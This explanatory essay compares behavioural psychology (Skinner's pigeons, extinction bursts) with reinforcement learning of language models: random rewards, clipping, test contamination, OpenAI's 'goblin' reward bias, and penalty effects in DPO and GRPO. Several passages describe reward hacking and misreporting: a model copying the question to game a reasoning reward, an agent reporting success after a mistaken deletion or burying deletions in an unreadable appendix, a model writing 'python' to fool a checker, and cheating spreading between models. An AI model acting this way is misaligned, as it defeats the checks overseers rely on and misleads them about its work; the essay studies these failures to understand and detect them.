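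A model could exploit the reward for sufficient reasoning by copying the question into its reasoning, so that the second model no longer needs to see the question separately. Yu and colleagues therefore removed any paraphrase of the question from the reasoning and scored the trained models again. The improvement remained, so copying did not explain it. However, they could run this check because they knew which trick to look for, and a judge of ordinary conversation has no complete list of the tricks a model might use.

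The agent that deletes a file by mistake and reports success would pose the same difficulty. TRACE would have no short correct answer to follow. A VICT-style checker could compare the deletions in the log with the agent's final message and penalise the message for omitting one, without penalising the useful work before it. But the agent could also satisfy the checker by listing every file it touched in an appendix too long for anyone to read.

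## Can feedback strengthen behaviour that did nothing to earn it?

*Superstitious behaviour* is behaviour strengthened by a reward that it did not cause. An animal can get food whatever it does, and a model can get a score unrelated to its output. This differs from late food or a single score for a long rollout, where some act did earn the reward but is hard to identify. Skinner believed he could produce superstitious behaviour in pigeons by feeding them at fixed intervals, whatever they did. Later experiments undermined much of his explanation, and the account that replaced it helps explain some odd results with language models.

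### Food on a clock

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner described putting hungry pigeons in a cage for a few minutes a day. A food hopper swung into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the birds were doing. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side, and the sixth made brushing movements towards the floor. None of the birds had done these things to any noticeable extent before the feedings began.

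Skinner attributed this to accidental pairing. The hopper arrives while the bird happens to be turning, so the bird turns more. That makes it more likely to be turning when the hopper next arrives, which strengthens the turning again. The interval between feedings has to be short, because the longer a bird goes after a meal, the more things it does and the more varied they are, and those unrewarded acts weaken the habit. Fifteen seconds worked well and a minute much less well, although an established ritual could survive a longer wait.

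Skinner fed one bird once a minute for many hours. It began by moving its head sharply to the left. The movement grew until the whole body turned with it, and eventually became a hop from the right foot to the left. On Skinner's account, the form could change because nothing in the procedure favoured one version over another. When he stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly quit. The hopping came back when he resumed the timed feeding. He then extinguished it a second time. When he resumed feeding again, the bird took up walking around the cage, and the hop never returned.

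### What pigeons do when food is coming

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure for much longer and kept better records. They gave four pigeons free food every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, with 64 feedings a day for dozens of days. An observer pressed buttons to record what each bird was doing and when.

The behaviour settled into two parts. Soon after a feeding, the birds circled, flapped their wings or moved along the wall, depending on the bird. As the next feeding approached, they pecked at the wall that held the hopper and kept pecking until the food came. All four birds came to do this on the 12-second schedule.

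The main problem for Skinner's account is explaining how the pecking began. If food strengthens whatever behaviour it happens to follow, the behaviour it follows most often should become dominant. For three of the four birds, that was holding the head in the hopper opening, which took up most of their time in the first few sessions. But they abruptly stopped doing this and began pecking instead. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked in an earlier session. Birds that had to peck a key to get food also behaved much like those that got it regardless of what they did.

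Staddon and Simmelhag thought the pecking was closer to the salivation of Pavlov's dogs. Food makes a pigeon peck, so a time that reliably precedes food comes to make it peck too. In an experiment they cite, pigeons kept pecking at a lit key that signalled food, even though each peck cancelled the food, which is hard to explain if birds repeat an act because it succeeded. They admitted that their account had gaps. One bird kept putting its head in the hopper until the schedule changed, and the theory doesn't explain why a pigeon should peck at the wall rather than at the feeder.

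In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas used Skinner's 15-second interval again and got a result that fits neither account. Within two days, their first four birds were behaving almost identically. They stepped from side to side along the hopper wall, bobbed their heads, swung their necks and bumped the wall with their breasts, but none pecked it. Several of Skinner's separate rituals, such as the pendulum swing and the sideways hop, look like pieces of this routine. When Timberlake and Lucas put the hopper in the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled instead, much as pigeons do when they forage on the ground. They concluded that frequent food brings out parts of the species' normal feeding behaviour and that the layout of the cage helps determine which parts. Pecking sometimes appeared in later experiments, with particular strains of pigeon or longer training.

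Part of Skinner's account holds up. Food that arrives regardless of behaviour can produce vigorous, repetitive behaviour and keep it going for hours. Consequences also have some influence, since Timberlake and Lucas could modify the wall routine, within limits, by making food depend on what the birds did. The bird that walked instead of hopping after its second extinction is easier to explain by chance than by a fixed reaction to food, although it was only one bird. But accidental pairing poorly explains which ritual appears, because the pigeons mostly did what pigeons already tend to do when food is near.

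### Rewarding a model at random

The closest counterpart in a language model is to score its outputs by tossing a coin. Something like this happens in ordinary training to every feature that the scorer ignores. For example, if a checker marks only the final answer to a sum, and opening a solution with "Certainly" doesn't affect the arithmetic, the reward is effectively random with respect to that word.

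On average, random reward does nothing. The policy-gradient update multiplies the advantage *A* by the direction that makes the sampled output *y* more likely. If the reward is independent of the output, the average of that product is the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

The sum on the right is the total probability of all possible outputs. It is always 1, so its gradient is zero. GRPO's baseline makes the average advantage zero as well.

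A single update can still strengthen behaviour that did nothing to earn its reward. If four of a group's eight rollouts open with "Certainly" and a coin toss decides each reward, the update will favour that opening 36 per cent of the time, disfavour it 36 per cent of the time, and do neither the remaining 27 per cent. Over many groups these pushes only roughly cancel, so the policy drifts randomly.

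A policy given random feedback can also get stuck. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers using one adjustable score, and each sampled answer gets an advantage of +1 or −1 at random. The score typically changes by η√(*p*(1 − *p*)) per update, where η is the learning rate and *p* is the probability of one of the answers. The change is 0.5η at *p* = 0.5 but only 0.1η at *p* = 0.99, so a policy that has drifted close to certainty moves slowly and may stay there for a long time. This is about as close as the algebra comes to Skinner's story, in which a few lucky pairings of behaviour and reward create a lasting habit.

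Clipping can also move the policy. Developers often make several updates on one batch of rollouts, and GRPO uses clipping to limit how far these updates take the policy from the version that generated the batch. In a common setting, updates stop pushing a token's probability further up or down once it has changed by more than a fifth in that direction. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel while the probability stays within that range. Outside the range, only pushes back toward it remain, so clipping tends to reverse large changes in a token's probability.

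However, common tokens may have no effective upper limit. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024, but the limit for a token with a probability of 0.85 would be 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so that token can rise to certainty unimpeded. Over many batches, this asymmetry could concentrate the policy on whatever it already tends to write, even though the reward carries no information.

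### A 21-point gain from coin tosses

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random reward could do far more than make a model's behaviour drift at random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of them.

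| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Randomly rewarding 70 per cent, 30 per cent or even 0.1 per cent of the outputs, instead of half, also led to large gains, though at different speeds. Rewarding none of them left the model unchanged, as the algebra requires.

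Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards hardly improved or got worse, so the gain must depend on something about Qwen. Researchers have proposed three explanations: clipping, leaked test problems and the strength of the starting model.

Shao and colleagues favour clipping as the explanation, and they found an existing habit that it could amplify. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It solved 61 per cent of the problems when it wrote code and 28 per cent when it didn't. Random reward raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 96 per cent. Writing code does help this model. Forcing it to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4 per cent without any training, while the same opening cut a Llama model's score from 36.8 to 15.2. But if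 the two success rates had stayed the same, the extra code would have added only about 10 points, which leaves roughly half of the gain unexplained.

When Shao and colleagues trained without clipping, neither the use of code nor the scores reliably increased. This is weaker evidence for the clipping explanation than it looks, because two of their three ways of avoiding clipping also left the model with an eighth as many updates. The third, deleting the clipping from the program, made training so erratic that some runs reached high scores anyway. In the abstract of their revised version, from February 2026, they nevertheless state the clipping explanation more firmly, and describe gains from random rewards as ones that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

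Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model did this for any problem in a set published later. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that random and other uninformative rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. It is one of several attempts to explain how this switch happens.

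Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems so that Qwen could not answer from memory. Training with correct rewards steadily improved its performance on these problems, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on a competition for American school students. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 questions, but on the 2025 questions, which were too recent for the model to have seen, no substitute for correct rewards added more than 4.5 points.

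However, the new arithmetic problems are newer than those in MATH-500 and also involve long calculations with awkward decimals, where a habit such as writing code may help less. Contamination alone also doesn't explain how random rewards improve recall, and Wu and colleagues use clipping to explain that. On their account, the memorised answers are the high-probability outputs that clipping amplifies, so contamination and clipping are partly complementary explanations.

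Wu and colleagues also found that the standard chat format, a set of markers around the question, considerably lowers the untrained Qwen model's score. Much of the improvement from training just brings the model back to what it can do without the markers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticize this kind of research, arguing that training should at least beat what the untrained model achieves with a better prompt.

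### Does the starting model decide?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both clipping and contamination as the main cause. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. The correction could still matter, because the ordinary update points in a random direction each time and so partly cancels itself out. A correction one seventeenth as large that always pointed the same way would add up to an equal change after about 300 updates.

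Their experiments are harder to dismiss. Qwen's score often rose when it was trained without clipping and sometimes fell with clipping, the reverse of what Shao and colleagues had reported for the same model. A stronger Llama model, distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 updates using random rewards without clipping, before its training broke down. It also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen model did not improve nearly as much, though it may well have seen the same leaked problems.

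Chen and colleagues explain this by the damage that random rewards do. If *c* of the *G* rollouts in a group are correct, the reward that should have gone to the correct ones but doesn't is, on average,

$$\frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}$$

In a group of 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. A strong model therefore loses less from random rewards than a middling one. But the same formula also gives the total useful signal that correct rewards would have provided, and random rewards destroy all of it on average, however strong the model is. The theory explains why a strong model's scores fluctuate less during training, but not why they go up.

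Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the model that writes the rollouts from the model that learns from them. They took two saved versions of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights. The later version had been trained on 5 billion additional tokens of more carefully selected text. They trained both versions on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination, and then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems.

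| Who wrote the rollouts | Average gain of the earlier version | Average gain of the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from either set of rollouts, so rollout quality can't be the whole explanation. Leaked answers can't be the whole explanation either, because the test problems were new. Mao and colleagues propose that random reward helps when a model already has the skills it needs but doesn't use them reliably. Prompts seem to matter too. Another OLMo version trained on prompts with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of the problem. Its score rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. When the instruction was missing too, no run scored above 23 per cent.

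Those high figures come from the luckiest runs. In one set of eight runs, four rose from 13.5 per cent to between 59 and 77.5 per cent, and those four produced most of the average gain of 26.8 points. At other points in the same stage of OLMo's training, random reward lowered the score by as much as 11.8 points on average. A developer who keeps the best of many random runs is also using the correct answers, because choosing the best run requires marking each run's answers against them.

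In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) regard the dispute as open because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The evidence fits a combination of causes better than any single one. Noise changes the policy, with or without a contribution from clipping, and the starting model determines whether the change is likely to be useful. On MATH-500, leaked problems and a badly chosen prompt make the gain look larger than it is.

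For both pigeons and models, the reward here contains no information about what to do, and the behaviour that appears comes from what the learner could already do. The mechanisms differ, because regular food makes a hungry pigeon behave as though it is about to eat, and nothing in a model's update corresponds to that.

### Where the goblins came from

A small, consistent bias in a reward can do more harm than a lot of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72 per cent on MATH-500 when the researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 76 per cent without errors. In another, with simpler arithmetic tasks, a checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write the word instead of solving the problem, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with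 a sound checker.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case in the company's own products. In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The model was putting the creatures into metaphors, and the increase didn't seem alarming at the time.

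With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the creatures became much more common, and this time there was a clue. ChatGPT let users choose a personality. One option was Nerdy, and its instructions were to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions alone could have made the model whimsical, so OpenAI looked at the training. It compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined.

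OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of creatures became more common in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instructions, which is a form of lock-in.

Reusing the model's outputs probably made the problem worse. Developers often use a model's rollouts as examples in later supervised fine-tuning. If the reward has made goblins more common, the examples contain more goblins, and a model that imitates them produces still more. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

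A small preference is enough to drive this loop. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's responses mention a goblin, and a filter keeps 60 per cent of those responses for the next round of training but only 50 per cent of the others. If the next model copies its examples faithfully, it will mention goblins in 1.2 per cent of responses. The figure rises to about 6 per cent after ten rounds and 28 per cent after twenty. A person picking the examples would presumably grow tired of goblins before then, but a fixed scorer would keep favouring them at the same rate. If the filter had no preference, the share would only drift up or down by chance.

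The loop can also pass a habit to a different model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models learned from transcripts, only 1.2 per cent of which showed cheating on the tests used for scoring. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions of creatures fell when OpenAI retired Nerdy. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions.

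The Nerdy reward tended to give outputs a higher score when they contained goblins or other creatures, even though goblins have nothing to do with a good answer. This differs from superstition in Skinner's experiment, where a clock delivered food at the same moment whether the bird turned or stood still. The remedy for the goblins was to change the reward. That wouldn't help against a true superstition, because there the reward doesn't depend on the behaviour.

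### Telling the cases apart

The most direct test is to remove the feature and score the output again. OpenAI's published comparison doesn't quite do this, because it compares two different answers to the same task. These differ in more than one word, and the ones with goblins may have been more playful throughout. If so, the scorer was rewarding playfulness rather than the goblins themselves. Someone could check by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the rewarded outputs, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the scores fall. They could also add goblins to plain outputs and see whether the scores rise. In a related experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers rephrased a model's responses and 43 per cent of the reward it had gained in training disappeared, so that share of the gain had depended on wording.

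The score can also drop because the edit made the sentence worse. Replacing the creature with a different one, or with an equally colourful metaphor that doesn't involve a creature, would help to rule this out.

A second test is to train the same starting model several times with random rewards and several times with the real reward, then compare the results. If the habit grows only with the real reward, the scorer caused it, but if it grows in most of the random runs, the scorer didn't. Mao and colleagues' results show why one or two runs aren't enough. By chance alone, the habit would increase in eight out of eight runs only about once in 256 times.

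| Why the habit grew | Score after removing it | Repeated runs with the real reward | Repeated runs with random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance pairing | Unchanged | Some up, some down | Some up, some down |
| The scorer favours it | Falls | Mostly up | Some up, some down |
| It accompanies something the scorer favours | Unchanged | Mostly up | Some up, some down |
| Training amplifies what the model already does | Unchanged | Mostly up | Mostly up |

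Real cases can mix these causes, and random-reward runs of a large model are expensive. Gupta and Joshi still recommend these runs as a standard control in research on checkable tasks, along with rewards for format alone and test problems written after the model's training data was collected.

Comparing contexts takes less work. OpenAI found the source of the goblins by noticing that they clustered under one personality, and found that they had spread by tracking the same words with and without that personality's instructions. Wu and colleagues similarly compared old problems with new ones. Such a comparison shows where a habit is strongest and how far it has spread, but it can't show by itself whether the reward caused the habit, because a personality's instructions may bring out the same words without any training.

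All of these tests require someone to suspect a particular habit first. Staff at OpenAI counted mentions of goblins because a colleague happened to notice a few, and they found the raccoons and ogres only when they went through the fine-tuning data. A habit with no odd word to search for, such as a slight tendency to agree with the user, would be much easier to miss.

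## What happens when a rewarded behaviour stops being rewarded?

OpenAI stopped rewarding mentions of goblins because it wanted fewer of them. Animal trainers often stop a reward to get the animal to try something new. An animal whose usual response no longer earns food tends to vary what it does, and some of the variations may be closer to what the trainer wants. A language model changes only if training penalises the old output or favours a different one, and a penalty can make its behaviour more or less varied.

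### Where new attempts come from

Shaping would stall if the learner repeated each rewarded approximation exactly, because the trainer would never see anything better to reward. Constant reward tends to make behaviour more repetitive. In 1969 David Eckerman and Robert Lanson recorded where pigeons pecked. The pecks landed fairly close together when every peck earned food, and were more spread out when only some pecks earned food or when the food stopped altogether. Richard Herrnstein had reported in 1961 that intermittent reward made pecks less scattered than constant reward did, but later experiments have not reproduced his result.

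Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010) say the best-established generalisation about variation is that behaviour varies more during extinction, with support from studies of pigeons, rats and people. They warn that this is hard to interpret, because stopping the food also changes what the animal expects, how often it eats and how fast it responds, any of which might produce the variation. Experimenters have also usually measured the same feature of the behaviour that the reward had been selecting, and that feature might vary more simply because reward no longer selects it.

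When the food stops, an animal keeps much of its old pattern of behaviour but does rare things more often. In 2001 Neuringer, Kornell and Olufs had rats make three responses in a row on two levers and a key, which allows 27 different sequences. In one experiment, a sequence earned food only if it made up no more than 5 per cent of the rat's choices. When the food stopped, the most and least common sequences stayed the same, but the rare ones took a larger share than before. The same thing happened after training in which only one sequence had earned food. The new behaviour available for shaping therefore comes mostly from things the animal already did occasionally.

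In 1969, Karen Pryor and two colleagues described an extreme use of withdrawn rewards. In each session, they waited for a porpoise to do something they had never seen it do, then rewarded that movement until the session ended. At the next session, they no longer rewarded it. The porpoises began to produce complicated new movements, some of which nobody had seen in the species before.

Researchers disagree about what the porpoises learned. They may have learned that novelty earns fish, or they may have varied their behaviour when each old trick stopped being rewarded, giving the trainers enough variation to select from. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* leans towards the second explanation, drawing on an argument by Machado and Tonneau. If only infrequent responses earn food, a response that keeps earning it becomes frequent, stops being rewarded and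 weakens. Responses that the animal has neglected then become more likely, and they earn food when they occur. On this account, a trainer who raises the criterion needs both to withhold food for the old approximation, which produces variation, and to reward the better variations, which keeps them.

The variation may take a while to appear. *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures to extinction* reports that pigeons mostly persisted with their learned choice during the first session without reward, and that sudden switches appeared only in later sessions. Other choices were temporary and most common in the first session. A trainer who sees no change after a few unrewarded attempts may need to wait longer.

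### Does the animal try harder first?

Many trainers and therapists also expect an *extinction burst*, a temporary increase in a behaviour just after its reward ends. A child whose tantrums no longer bring attention may scream louder for a while. Bursts can be dangerous in a clinic, but they could help with shaping, since a dog that pushes a door harder gives its trainer harder pushes to reward.

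The best-known clinical figures come from a 1999 review by Lerman, Iwata and Wallace of 41 sets of data from the treatment of self-injury. Bursts occurred in 39 per cent of cases. The figure was 62 per cent when therapists used extinction alone and 15 per cent when they combined it with another treatment, such as rewarding a better behaviour. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* (Leaf, Cihon and colleagues, 2021), an article about behavioural treatment for autism, discusses the review.

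Such figures depend on what counts as a burst. Lerman and Iwata counted one only when the behaviour rose above the highest level it had reached while it was still rewarded. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* suggests that this strict rule may partly explain why bursts look uncommon. It compared resurgence, the return of an earlier, extinguished behaviour, with the lower level during treatment and found many more cases.

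Katz and Lattal, and separately Nist and Shahan, have argued that many apparent bursts are artefacts of measurement. One problem is that the recorded rate includes the time an animal spends eating. Suppose a rat presses a lever 40 times a minute when it isn't eating, but eats for half of each minute, so the experimenter records 20 presses a minute. When the food stops, the rat slows to 30 presses a minute but now presses for the whole minute. The recorded rate rises by 50 per cent, although the rat is pressing more slowly.

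Experiments on force have a similar weakness. Alessandri and Lattal (2025), in *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion*, point out that in two older studies, one of children and one of rats, the equipment stopped measuring a press once it reached the force needed for a reward, but recorded the full force during extinction. Presses could therefore appear to become stronger even if they had not changed.

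Alessandri and Lattal ran a new experiment with 15 students, who pressed a sensor with their left thumb for points worth one euro cent each. The required force depended on each student's strength. Five students always had to press hard, five always had to press gently, and five started with the hard requirement and moved down to the gentle one in steps. After 12 to 20 minutes of training and a two-minute break, pressing earned no points for five minutes.

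Whether these students showed a burst depends on the comparison. Leaving out the first two minutes of training, only five of the 15 pressed harder during extinction than they had in training, and one of those five did so only near the end of extinction. But all 15 reached a higher peak in the first minute of extinction than in the last minute of training. Several students had also pressed hard at the start of each training session, when they were still earning points, so some of the peaks in early extinction may have come from returning after a break.

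The students also pressed with more variable force when the points stopped. Greater variability produces both harder and softer presses, so the hardest press can get harder even if the average force does not increase. Some of the apparent extra effort may therefore be the same variability that Eckerman and Lanson saw in their pigeons' pecks. The difference hardly matters to a trainer, who can reward a harder press either way.

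Appetite affects persistence too. Lambert, Hayward and colleagues (2026), in *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated*, studied 90 adults with disabilities, nearly all of whom earned snacks or sounds they liked by rolling a die. Those who had been willing to work harder for a reward tended to persist longer after it stopped, though the correlation was too weak to guide treatment. An earlier analysis of 69 of these people found that they persisted less if they had just had nearly as much of the reward as they wanted. Even so, no condition eliminated bursts. A model has no appetite, so it should not show this effect.

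### Where a penalty sends the probability

The simplest policy gradient has no baseline, so a score of zero does not change the probability of the unrewarded output. That output becomes less likely only when another output is rewarded. With a baseline, a below-average score makes the output less likely, so other outputs must become more likely.

Which ones gain depends on how likely the penalised output was. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible output. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose a policy chooses between three outputs, A, B and C, and gets an advantage of −1 for output *i* with a learning rate of 1. The logits change by

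$$\Delta z_i=-(1-p_i),\qquad \Delta z_j=p_j\quad\text{for every other output } j$$

The penalised logit falls, and every other logit rises by the probability of its own output. The table shows the result of one such step, calculated from the formula rather than measured in a trained model.

| Output penalised | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
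| A, the commonest | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| C, the rarest | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Penalising the most common output makes the policy more varied. As with Neuringer's rats, the alternatives become more common but the order of preference stays the same. However, the rats' rarest sequences became more common relative to the others, whereas the model mostly shifts to its second choice, B, which grows by 44 per cent while C grows by only 18 per cent.

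Penalising the rarest output, C, makes the policy narrower. B falls from 0.25 to 0.18, although only C was penalised, because A's logit rises by 0.70 and B's by only 0.25. Almost two thirds of A's gain comes from B. If A and B had shared C's lost probability in proportion to their own, B would have risen slightly.

When a model samples its own outputs, these effects can balance. If it samples A 70 per cent of the time, B 25 per cent and C 5 per cent, and every output gets the same penalty, the average change in each logit is exactly zero. A model whose outputs all fail equally therefore has no average tendency to vary more, unlike a pigeon, which becomes more variable when nothing it does earns food.

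The model will shift away from A only if another behaviour earns more. Suppose A now earns 0 while B and C each earn 1. The average reward is 0.30, and the expected changes in the logits are −0.21 for A, +0.175 for B and +0.035 for C. The policy becomes more varied, but B's logit rises five times as much as C's because the model produces B five times as often. If the developers want C, they have to reward it more than B.

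### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) uses the term *squeezing effect* for the narrowing that a badly aimed penalty causes. Probability moves to whatever output the model already favours. The less likely the penalised output was, the more the favoured output gains relative to what the penalised output loses. In the table above, A gains about 1.1 times as much probability as B loses when training penalises B, and about 2.7 times as much as C loses when training penalises C.

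The effect persists even when the penalised output already has almost no probability. If A and B start at 0.70 and 0.30 and C is practically impossible, the same penalty on C still raises A to 0.78 and lowers B to 0.22.

This matters most for training on stored pairs of responses. A common method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), widens the gap between the log-probabilities of a preferred response and a rejected one, relative to the gap in the starting model. Both responses can become less likely while the gap grows. If the preferred response falls from a probability of 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.01, the preferred response goes from being as likely as the rejected one to being five times as likely. This change lowers the DPO loss, even though the model now gives other responses more often.

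In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in a small three-class classifier. They first trained it to choose class 0, then penalised class 1. The probabilities of classes 1 and 2 both fell, and only that of class 0 rose. They also tracked preferred, rejected and most probable responses while using DPO to train two older language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B.

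The remedy adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, which calculates each update at a slightly shifted set of weights. For penalties, it reverses the usual direction of the shift, which slows the growth in probability of the model's most probable output. In the language models, this made the preferred responses more likely, slowed the fall of the rejected ones and stopped the most probable responses from becoming more likely. The method shifts only the weights of the output layer, so it adds almost no computation. The theory assumes that the rest of the network stays fixed, which is not true of most language model training, so the tests on real models are stronger evidence than the proof.

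The choice of rejected responses also matters. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, traces the squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model has already learned to avoid. DPO makes smaller updates once the gap between two responses is large, but penalising easy negatives often still does harm.

Ren and Sutherland had proposed a more direct solution, which is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before starting DPO. This teaches the model responses that it will later have to avoid, but it also means that they are no longer improbable when DPO penalises them, so the penalties have probability to remove. Razin and colleagues instead recommended discarding the pairs that make preferred responses less likely, which avoids those updates but loses some data.

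Training on fresh rollouts reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences, and almost any particular response of several hundred tokens is extremely improbable. Still, most tokens in a fresh rollout are ones the model was likely to write at that point, whereas a stored response from another writer may contain many unlikely ones. Even fresh rollouts include the occasional unlikely token, and penalising that token when the attempt fails can squeeze the alternatives at that position.

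### Penalties that hold back correct answers

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found another side effect of penalties in GRPO, which does use fresh rollouts. Sometimes an update barely raises the probability of a group's correct attempts, or even lowers it, even though those attempts all have positive advantages. Deng and colleagues call this *lazy likelihood displacement*.

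Researchers tested how penalties for failed rollouts affect the correct ones, using three small models on mathematics questions. For each question, they sampled eight rollouts and kept the question only if some succeeded and some failed. They then made one GRPO update, measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct rollouts, and restored the original weights before the next question. When they repeated the test without the penalties, the log-probability of the correct rollouts usually rose much more, in many cases several times as much. With a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model, ordinary GRPO made correct rollouts less likely on a substantial share of the questions.

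The failures on the worst-affected questions were near misses, either almost right or right but in the wrong format. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30, of which there are nine. It listed the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stopped at 27, so it missed 29 and answered eight. GRPO penalised every token in this attempt, including the correct list of primes that successful attempts also needed.

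Deng and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a penalised token does more of this damage when the model represents it similarly to tokens in the correct attempts. They then used the theory to predict which questions would suffer most. The predictions identified five of the ten worst-affected questions for one model and six of the ten for another. Picking at random would have found about two.

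However, a small gain for a correct attempt isn't always a problem. A sound first step that all eight rollouts share gets no net reinforcement, but it doesn't need any because the model already takes it every time. Weak reinforcement is more serious when the step is still uncommon, or when correct attempts become less likely overall.

Removing all the penalties also reduced accuracy on new problems, even though it made the sampled correct answers more likely. On five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1 per cent after ordinary GRPO and 39.8 per cent when training counted only the successes.

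Deng and colleagues therefore proposed a selective remedy, which they call NTHR. It compares the tokens in the failed attempts with those in the correct ones and reduces or removes the penalty on the tokens most likely to hold the correct ones back. In the single-update tests, this consistently increased the gains of correct attempts, while sparing the same number of tokens at random helped only a little. Full training gave these average scores on the five tests:

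| Model | Training problems | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepScaler, which is harder | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |

The improvement appears in every row, but some of it comes from very few questions. For the 3B model, nearly all of the gain comes from one test, AMC, where the score rose from 35 to 47.5 per cent. Each question on that test is worth 2.5 points, so the difference is five questions. The same model did slightly worse on two of the other four tests. The evidence from the single-update experiments that penalties can hold back correct answers is stronger than the evidence from the final scores that NTHR makes a large difference.

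Near misses may still be the most useful failures to learn from. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret in which near misses taught a model much more than random wrong answers did. Their finding is compatible with Deng and colleagues' results. A near miss helps the model locate an error because so much of the attempt is right, and penalizing the whole attempt loses this benefit. The paper also proposes training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

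### Learning only from failures

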